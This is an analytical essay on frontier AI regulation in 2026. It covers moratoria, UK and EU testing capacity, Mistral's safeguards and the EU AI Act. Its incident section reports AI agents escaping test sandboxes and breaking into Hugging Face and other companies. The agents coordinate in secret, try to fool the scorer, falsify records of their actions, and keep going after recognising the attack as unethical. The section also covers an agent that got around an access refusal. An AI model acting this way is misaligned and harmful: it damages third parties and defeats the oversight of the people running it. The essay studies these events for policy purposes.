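Mensch's complaint that a slowdown preserves the existing order may apply less to a moratorium. A moratorium that banned only advances beyond today's best models would stop the leaders but let the followers catch up. It might therefore shrink Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead more than Amodei's proposal would, which makes it difficult to accuse Krueger of helping them.

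An indefinite ban on large training runs might be easier to enforce than Amodei's rules. Inspectors would mainly have to detect the runs, which need thousands of processors and a great deal of electricity. Under Amodei's rules, they would have to judge whether each company's safeguards were good enough. But better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so a ban would become harder to enforce over time. It would also need the agreement of the United States and China, and neither government has shown any interest in stopping.

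### Britain, and whether public bodies can judge

Britain has a public body that specialises in testing frontier models but no law on them. The government founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and companies give it access voluntarily. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Companies can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. *A outra metade da “fronteira” da IA*, an opinion column on the Portuguese news site ECO, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5.1 model so tightly that even AISI had no access. By November AISI was working with Anthropic as an evaluator, which shows how much the institute's access depends on the company.

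The Commission, by contrast, has had the legal power to evaluate models itself since August, but ECO's columnist could find no sign by mid-September that it had done so. In June the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models, was still asking outside experts to help define a qualified, independent evaluator. In July the Commission admitted that most organisations that evaluate models before release were outside the EU. It called the shortage urgent and proposed to build European capacity in 2027.

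For now the Commission relies heavily on the companies. Virkkunen said it had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, along with guidelines on how outsiders should evaluate the models. If the companies choose those outsiders, the Commission has only partly answered Kersting's objection.

In 2025 the AI Office had a little over 125 staff, including lawyers and administrators, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff. A rough calculation suggests what the work might require. Suppose that ten companies each release four important models a year, and that five specialists need two months to examine each one:

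10 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 400 months of work a year, or about 33 full-time specialists.

Even if the true number were three times as high, a government could afford it. Finding the people would be harder, because the laboratories want the same specialists and can pay them far more. Virkkunen acknowledged that models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes expertise and time.

Funding also can't make up for late access to models. Regnier said in September that the EU had access to most of the latest models and that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing some of them. But according to ECO, ENISA received Mythos 5 only months after Anthropic had given an early version to a group of mostly American partners. A regulator that receives a model months late can still find faults, but it can't prevent any harm the model has already caused.

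Closer cooperation would help both Britain, which has more testers, and the EU, which has stronger legal powers. In her September speech, von der Leyen promised joint work with Britain and Canada on evaluating models and giving early warning of dangers. Help Net Security noted that her announced steps amounted to "partnerships and a meeting". To do more, the governments would have to agree on which confidential information they could share, and companies would probably resist letting one regulator pass their secrets to another country's testers.

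## What incidents and published safeguards show about each side's practice

Outsiders mostly depend on AI companies to tell them what has gone wrong in their labs. They have more evidence than usual about the 2026 break-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account and OpenAI let outside investigators read its agents' logs. These documents are the best available test of Mensch's negligence charge, and they support much of it.

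### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and the company's other systems. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so safety depended heavily on the isolation.

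OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the isolation failed. The agents could reach one shared service, which supplied software packages. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes there, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

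On 4 July the agents' activity caused the service to fail. The next day, OpenAI found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. They then got past the network controls through another flaw, which nobody had known about.

Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

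Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to connect the two events on 20 July, and it went public on 21 July. That was quick measured from the last alarm, but it was 24 days after the alarm in June and about eight weeks after staff first saw agents on the internet.

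Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part. But of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% quickly joined.

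OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their tasks. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. Some had already worked out how to produce the "flag" that was supposed to prove success, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got it.

The investigators took no payment and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note a removal. But they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's repairs were outside their remit, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those.

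### Anthropic's three intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to intrusions at three organisations.

The tests required a model to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic ran them with an outside firm, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two left the test machines connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no connection.

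- **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further.
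- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest intrusions date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, contacted the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It therefore found the earliest intrusions about three months after they happened and disclosed them about a week later. Neither of the two organisations it could initially reach had noticed the intrusions.

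### The Medicare, Meta and Google cases

In the Australian Medicare case, an OpenAI agent collecting health statistics got around a refusal of access during ordinary work rather than a hacking test. TecnoAndroid dates the incident to June and Constantin to September, which is probably when it became public. If so, disclosure took about three months. Supervision failed, but the harm seems to have been small. It is unclear who first disclosed the incident.

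Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins during the summer and early autumn. After the first two companies disclosed theirs, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. A pattern is more plausible with four companies. But the dates, scale and failed safeguards in the Meta and Google cases remain unclear, so they can't help much to show whether carelessness or model behaviour was the cause.

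### Carelessness or model behaviour

An intrusion needs an agent that oversteps its task and a barrier that fails to hold it:

expected intrusions = number of runs × share of runs in which an agent oversteps × share of those that containment misses.

Mensch is talking about containment, while the laboratories' warnings are mostly about how the models behave. A company can reduce intrusions by improving either, so evidence of bad containment doesn't show that the models were behaving well.

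There is strong evidence of bad containment, some of it from Anthropic. Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and test environment around a model). It says that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs live could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely. This conclusion is close to what Mensch says, and it is convenient for a company that sells the models, because a badly connected test machine is easier to fix than a badly behaved model.

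OpenAI's errors look worse to me than Anthropic's in one respect, and the order of events shows why.

OpenAI's monitoring worked in June, and people decided to let the test continue. In July the company found an administrator-level compromise and restarted testing two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

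The test itself was also faulty. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(93 ÷ 22) ÷ (7 ÷ 78) ≈ 47.

Removing the impossible tasks might have eliminated most of the agents' reason to start looking for a way out. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it gave them the software and standing instructions it uses for customers. Better set-ups can apparently affect both how often agents overstep and whether they succeed.

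Other findings are harder to attribute to the set-up because they concern the models' training, which a stronger sandbox would not undo. Models learn partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and makes the methods behind them more likely. OpenAI discovered that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original used a flaw in the exercise to obtain the original, copied it and received full credit. Cheating and probing of off-limits systems both became more common over the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

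The agents' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Wijk and colleagues read it and report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Early reports had suggested that the agents didn't know they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Hugging Face had only the traces that the agents left on its systems, not their reasoning.

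Anthropic's models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself it was still in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic sees a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, though it warns that three incidents aren't an experiment. If that trend were real, it would weaken Amodei's case for slowing down. OpenAI's experience suggests the opposite trend, since its more capable internal model was responsible for most of the attack.

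OpenAI fixed known faults on 5 and 6 July, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate and another way out. This supports the laboratories' view that capable models will keep finding openings. Mensch could fairly answer that the repairs were half-hearted, because the agents kept their access to the same service, which OpenAI removed from the test environment only after 20 July.

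The Medicare case shows a limit to containment. Engineers can disconnect a hacking test from the internet, but an agent that collects public statistics has to go online. Its operator can restrict which sites it visits and what it does there, but still has to rely to some extent on the agent to accept a refusal.

Carelessness explains much of how the agents got into other organisations' systems, but not why they kept going when they had reason to stop. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour and whether the companies' remedies would address the causes. Investigating a single incident this way could take weeks or months. For now, most of the evidence about training comes from OpenAI, which had little to gain by admitting that it had rewarded cheating.

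The record supports "negligence" better than Mensch's word "cover". Hugging Face forced public discussion of the subject, but outsiders know about the ignored alarm and the impossible tasks because OpenAI described them. Anthropic also disclosed intrusions that its victims had not noticed.

### Mistral's safeguards and test results

Mistral's Pierre Stock told Reuters in October that the company's Large 4 model had also tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and prevented it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. If he is right, Mistral's containment worked as Mensch says it should, but the attempt by a European model also undermines the idea that the problem comes only from careless American engineering. His remark is much weaker evidence than the American reports, because it doesn't include the number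 of runs, a description of the attempt or outside confirmation.

The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that Mistral had cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities test Large 4 before releasing the weights. Cybernews adds that the testers would get a version with fewer restrictions, which is the right way to look for dangerous abilities. It is unclear which authorities took part or what they found.

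Mistral was still training the model when it released the preview. According to the Russian report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), three more weeks of reinforcement learning improved the model's programming and defensive cybersecurity abilities. Unless the testers also examined the final version, they approved a weaker model than the one people can now download.

Mistral's main safety figure in the same report is that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests on three public tests, which Mistral says is the best result for any open model. These tests mostly measure whether a model helps people who want to do harm, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent with a legitimate task will break into someone's computer to finish it, as happened in the summer.

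Mistral also advertises the model's willingness to do security work that its rivals refuse. In Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Large 4 scores 82% on a test of finding and repairing software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scores 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1%, having declined some of the tasks. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's argument that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that attackers get around the closed models' refusals anyway. The argument is reasonable, and other open models of similar ability were already available. But the refusals Mistral criticizes are one of the safeguards its rivals rely on.

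Independent ratings of Mistral's safety are mostly old, and they conflict. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) found that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 40 times as likely to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as the OpenAI and Anthropic models it compared them with. Enkrypt sells AI security, so it has an interest in alarming results. The benchmark consortium MLCommons rated an older model "Very Good", the second-highest of five grades, in *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*. MLCommons tested that model with a filter checking its answers, which a user who runs the weights at home can leave out.

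Mistral warns customers who host its models themselves that the weights do not include the protections on its own service, and that they need to supply their own. In August it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model for detecting unsafe content, which the company says outperforms models up to seven times its size. These customers can use Shieldstral as a safeguard, but nothing requires them to.

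Mistral's documentation is uneven. The AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) scored the form of the company's public training-data summary for one small model at about 85% for transparency and 82% for usefulness. But Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing which of its products supply user data for training, and NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the training and testing data for Mistral Large 3 as undisclosed. These sources assess openness, which makes safety easier to check but doesn't show that the models are safe.

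### What each company publishes

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to set out what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

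The four American companies have published frameworks. It is unclear whether Mistral has published one that meets the commitment. If it hasn't, that would be awkward, because Mistral accuses others of negligence.

Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to *Mistral AI* in the unofficial directory Europe Alternatives. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories commit to a safety and security framework for models with systemic risk, and that Meta declined to sign because of concerns about innovation in Europe. Mistral's own pages, *Mistral Large 3.0* and *Mistral Medium 3.0*, classify those models simply as general-purpose AI. The classification of the larger Large 4 matters more, but it is unclear.

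| Company | Safety framework | Account of its own incidents in 2026 | Outside scrutiny in 2026 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Promised in 2024; publication unclear | Stock's remark in October that Large 4 tried to leave its test environment | Security firms and state authorities tested Large 4; findings unclear | Signed |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023 | Report of 30 July on three intrusions | METR and the American and British institutes act as evaluators | Signed |
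| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023 | Technical report of 26 August on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood researchers investigated on site | Signed |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024 | Disclosed a break-in; details unclear | Unclear | Signed |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, first published in 2025 | Disclosed a break-in; details unclear | Unclear | Declined |

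On this evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI tell the public considerably more than Mistral does. The table compares disclosure and does not rank the companies by safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both had frameworks in place when their agents broke into other people's systems. These frameworks mostly cover what a model can do and which safeguards it needs, while the summer's failures were in connections, credentials and alarms.

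### Why a clean record proves little

Mistral has disclosed no break-in like those the American companies have disclosed, but this doesn't necessarily favour Mensch. The companies probably don't have similar models, run similar numbers of tests or search their records equally hard.

Large 4 is less capable than Astra. On another of the cybersecurity tests that Tom's Hardware reports, Large 4 scored 16% and Astra scored 37%, even though Astra declined some tasks. A weaker model is less likely to find an unknown flaw in its sandbox, so the same sandbox looks safer with Large 4 in it.

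The number of tests matters too. Suppose that a company exactly as careless as Anthropic, with equally capable models, ran 10,000 tests of this kind. At one affected run in 23,500, its chance of having no intrusion at all would be

(1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 65%.

The true figure would be higher, because four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same faulty exercise. A clean record would therefore be the most likely outcome for such a company, and it could mistake its luck for competence. Companies that do little testing for dangerous abilities will also have few accidents during tests, so they deserve little credit for a low count.

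Judging companies by the number of incidents they disclose would also reward those that never look for any. If Anthropic had not reviewed its old logs, it would still appear to have had no intrusions, since neither it nor the first victims it contacted had noticed any. It is unclear whether Mistral has done a similar search.

Open weights make the comparison harder still. Anthropic and OpenAI could reconstruct what their agents did because they could read the logs of the systems the agents ran on. If an agent built on a downloaded copy of Large 4 breaks into a hospital, Mistral will have no logs to search, and the hospital may not be able to identify the model. Hugging Face caught its intruder in July but didn't know whose model it was until OpenAI came forward.

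## What European Union law requires of frontier developers

The AI Act makes some reporting compulsory, whereas the American companies chose to publish their reports on the summer's break-ins. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to punish those that don't. The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral come under the same rules.

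### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

Under the Act, a company that develops a model and puts it on the market is a provider. The first step is to decide whether the model is general-purpose. The criteria in the Commission's guidelines are at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, an ability to generate language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of tasks, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The compute figure is only a guide. A weather model could exceed it and still fall outside the rules because it does one kind of job.

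The compute threshold for the systemic-risk category is a hundred times higher. Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The last two are relevant to the models behind agents.

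Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. Companies plan their compute before a large training run, so the notice can be due before the model exists. Mistral Large 4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP over two months, would have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold about halfway through. If Mistral had planned a run of that size, its two weeks would have begun when it knew the total.

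A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if it fails to persuade the Commission, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. A company that used its compute badly and fell far behind the leaders might have a case. Mistral would have difficulty making that argument because Mensch publicly plays down the American lead.

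If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

The 10^25 threshold is becoming outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original number.

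### What providers must do

Article 53 imposes four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

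These duties mostly concern records and would do little to keep an agent inside its test environment. The safety duties are in Article 55 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*) and apply only to models with systemic risk. A provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model. It must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay", and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

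Article 55 doesn't list specific tests or set a deadline in days. The columnist at ECO complains that it requires "state of the art" testing without specifying the protocol, timing or length of the tests. General wording suits a field where a test can become useless within a year, but it leaves much of the practical content to the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties in Article 53, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so if Large 4 is in that category, Mistral has the same duties for it as OpenAI has for Astra.

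Some of those duties work badly for open models, because the provider can't recall copies that people have downloaded. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights. The Italian authorities acted under data-protection law rather than the AI Act, but an order to withdraw a model under the Act would run into the same problem.

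A developer outside the EU has to appoint a representative there. This gives the Commission a contact, but no control over the model's weights. CEPS therefore proposes placing duties on the platforms that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. That might slow the spread of a dangerous model, but CEPS points out that copies also spread through mirrors and torrents.

The rules for providers mostly don't apply to people who modify an open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone counts as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Mistral's Large 4, that would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who did it would probably take on none of Mistral's duties.

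### The safety procedure in the Code of Practice

The version of the Code published in July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to systemic-risk models. Companies can show compliance by following the Code until the EU has a formal technical standard. Those that don't follow it must show compliance in another adequate way.

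1. The company writes a framework describing how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will use and who is responsible. It has four weeks to do this after notifying the Commission.
2. It assesses the model's risks, and always considers four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
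3. Independent outside evaluators test the model too. The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.
4. The company decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, quotes the commitment to "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they are.
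5. It sends the AI Office a model report with its reasons and results, normally by the time of release. The report also covers how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.
6. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring may therefore report long after the harm without missing the deadline, although it might then breach other duties.

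The procedure constrains companies mainly through its fourth step, which relies heavily on the company's own judgment. The company defines acceptable risk and then decides whether its model meets that definition. The AI Office can dispute the company's reasoning but has no official limit to compare it with. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator also matters more than its drafters may have hoped, because most of the leading evaluators are, as the Commission admits, outside the EU.

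Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help following the chapter, for example with external evaluation. The EU's definitions of small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" companies go up to 750 employees and roughly €150 million in annual turnover. Mistral expects revenue of at least €1 billion this year, so it is too big to qualify.

By 30 July 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed any of it. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

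Meta must comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. Without signing, it has to design its own way of proving compliance, and it has no commitments under the Code for the Commission to take into account when setting a fine. xAI is in the same position on copyright and transparency.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where these discussions aren't enough.

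Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, through the model's programming interface or source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it.

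Outsiders can trigger this process. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. The Office has two weeks to process a complete alert, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission, and whistleblowers have their own reporting tool.

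Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider before deciding. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

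Based on this year's revenue, the maximum would be more than $1 billion for Anthropic and about €30 million for Mistral. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of a smaller company's turnover, though the Act also requires fines to be proportionate. Losing access to the European market would probably hurt a large American company more than a fine. If the EU supplied a tenth of its revenue, a one-year ban would cost it more than three times the maximum fine.

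#### The first formal requests

The best-documented formal steps are two sets of information requests from August. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other asked about copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in the informal discussions. ECO appears to merge the two, since it reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety. The Commission has not publicly named the companies that received the safety questions.

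Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is probably better placed to know, because his firm represents model providers. The later date may be when the news came out. He adds that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. A provider would be unwise to treat such a letter as optional, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

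Before the powers took effect, researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission acted within a month, but used its mildest formal power.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. If examining 40 new models a year takes about 33 full-time specialists, only about three people would be left to check the companies' reports or investigate an incident.

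### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for purposes such as recruitment, where a mistake can seriously harm someone. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

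Constantin reports that the EU left the systemic-risk rules for frontier models unchanged, and Articles 51 to 53 and 101 keep their original substance in the consolidated text.

Supervision changed somewhat. Mondaq describes a power under Article 75a to inspect a provider's premises and interview people, which appears to be new because the original Act had no such article. It concerns AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model. The maker of an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT could therefore face an inspection, even though the rules for the underlying model have not changed.

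Under an older delay that still applies, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027 (European Commission, 2025). Few of them will be near the frontier by then.

### Models that companies use only internally

Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, thinks the Act offers little protection against accidents during development. He argues that it generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before release. He finds the Digital Services Act no more helpful, because it applies to designated platforms and search engines, and an internal model is usually not part of either.

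The Act's text supports him well. For general-purpose models, the Act applies to providers that place them on the EU market, which means making them available there for the first time. The definition of such a model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development activity before release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, interprets these provisions the same way.

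Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads the Act the other way. His argument depends on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. The Act covers a system once its provider puts it into service, which can include supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union".

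According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. On Pistillo's reading, if a company gives its engineers a coding agent built on an unreleased model, the duties for that model begin then, even if no customer ever uses it.

Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect anyone's rights. But the end of the recital excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption. Pistillo adds that under the narrower reading, the Act would oddly cover a modest internal system built on a specialised model but not the company's most powerful general model.

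Pistillo's reading has three weaknesses. First, a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, and the articles refer to placing models on the market. Second, an agent used only by engineers in San Francisco is hard to describe as in service "in the Union". Use by staff at a Dublin office might be enough, but it would be strange for a model's safety to depend on that. Third, Pistillo accepts that the Act arguably doesn't cover testing done before a company starts using a model internally.

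The Act also exempts models made and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks few frontier models would qualify, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. An AI system that helps build next year's commercial model seems to be used for product research.

Under either reading, a company that markets a model has duties covering the model's earlier stages. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the Code requires assessments along the "entire model lifecycle", including before release. The Commission's guidelines start that lifecycle at the beginning of the main training run. The gap is therefore smaller than it first appears for a model that a company later sells in Europe, and largest for one that it never sells.

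This makes the law awkward to apply during a test. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and then cancelled. If the duties before release depend on whether a model is eventually sold, a commercial decision in September could change the legal status of a test in August. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a provider that had no plans to sell in the EU could dispute this.

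Huijts's reading seems better for research prototypes and early tests. Pistillo's case is stronger for agents that a company's European staff already use in their daily work. Pistillo calls the question open in his preprint, and only the Court of Justice can finally settle it.

### How much of Amodei's plan Europe already requires

Constantin wrote that "much of what [Amodei] describes" in his September essay had been binding in the EU since August 2025. That is fair for testing, risk assessment and security, but less fair for embedded evaluators, the essay's main practical commitment. The five principles of November go even further beyond European law.

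| Amodei's proposal | Nearest EU rule | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks when training starts, before internal use and before release | Article 55 requires risk assessment; the Code extends it over the model's lifecycle | Close for models sold in the EU; disputed for internal ones |
| Disclose serious incidents publicly | Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office | Partial |
| Protect weights and technical secrets, and let outsiders test the defences | Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity | Close on protection, weaker on outside tests |
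| Have government or licensed bodies test frontier models | Providers test their own models; Code signatories add outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own evaluations | Partial |
| Admit evaluators permanently, with access like an employee's | None | Missing |
| Let government block training, internal use or release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market | Partial |
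| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve later ones | None; signatories describe such use in their model reports | Missing |
| Have an agency set capability thresholds and the safeguards for each | Signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk | Weak |
| Give companies antitrust relief to coordinate on safety | No special exemption | Missing |

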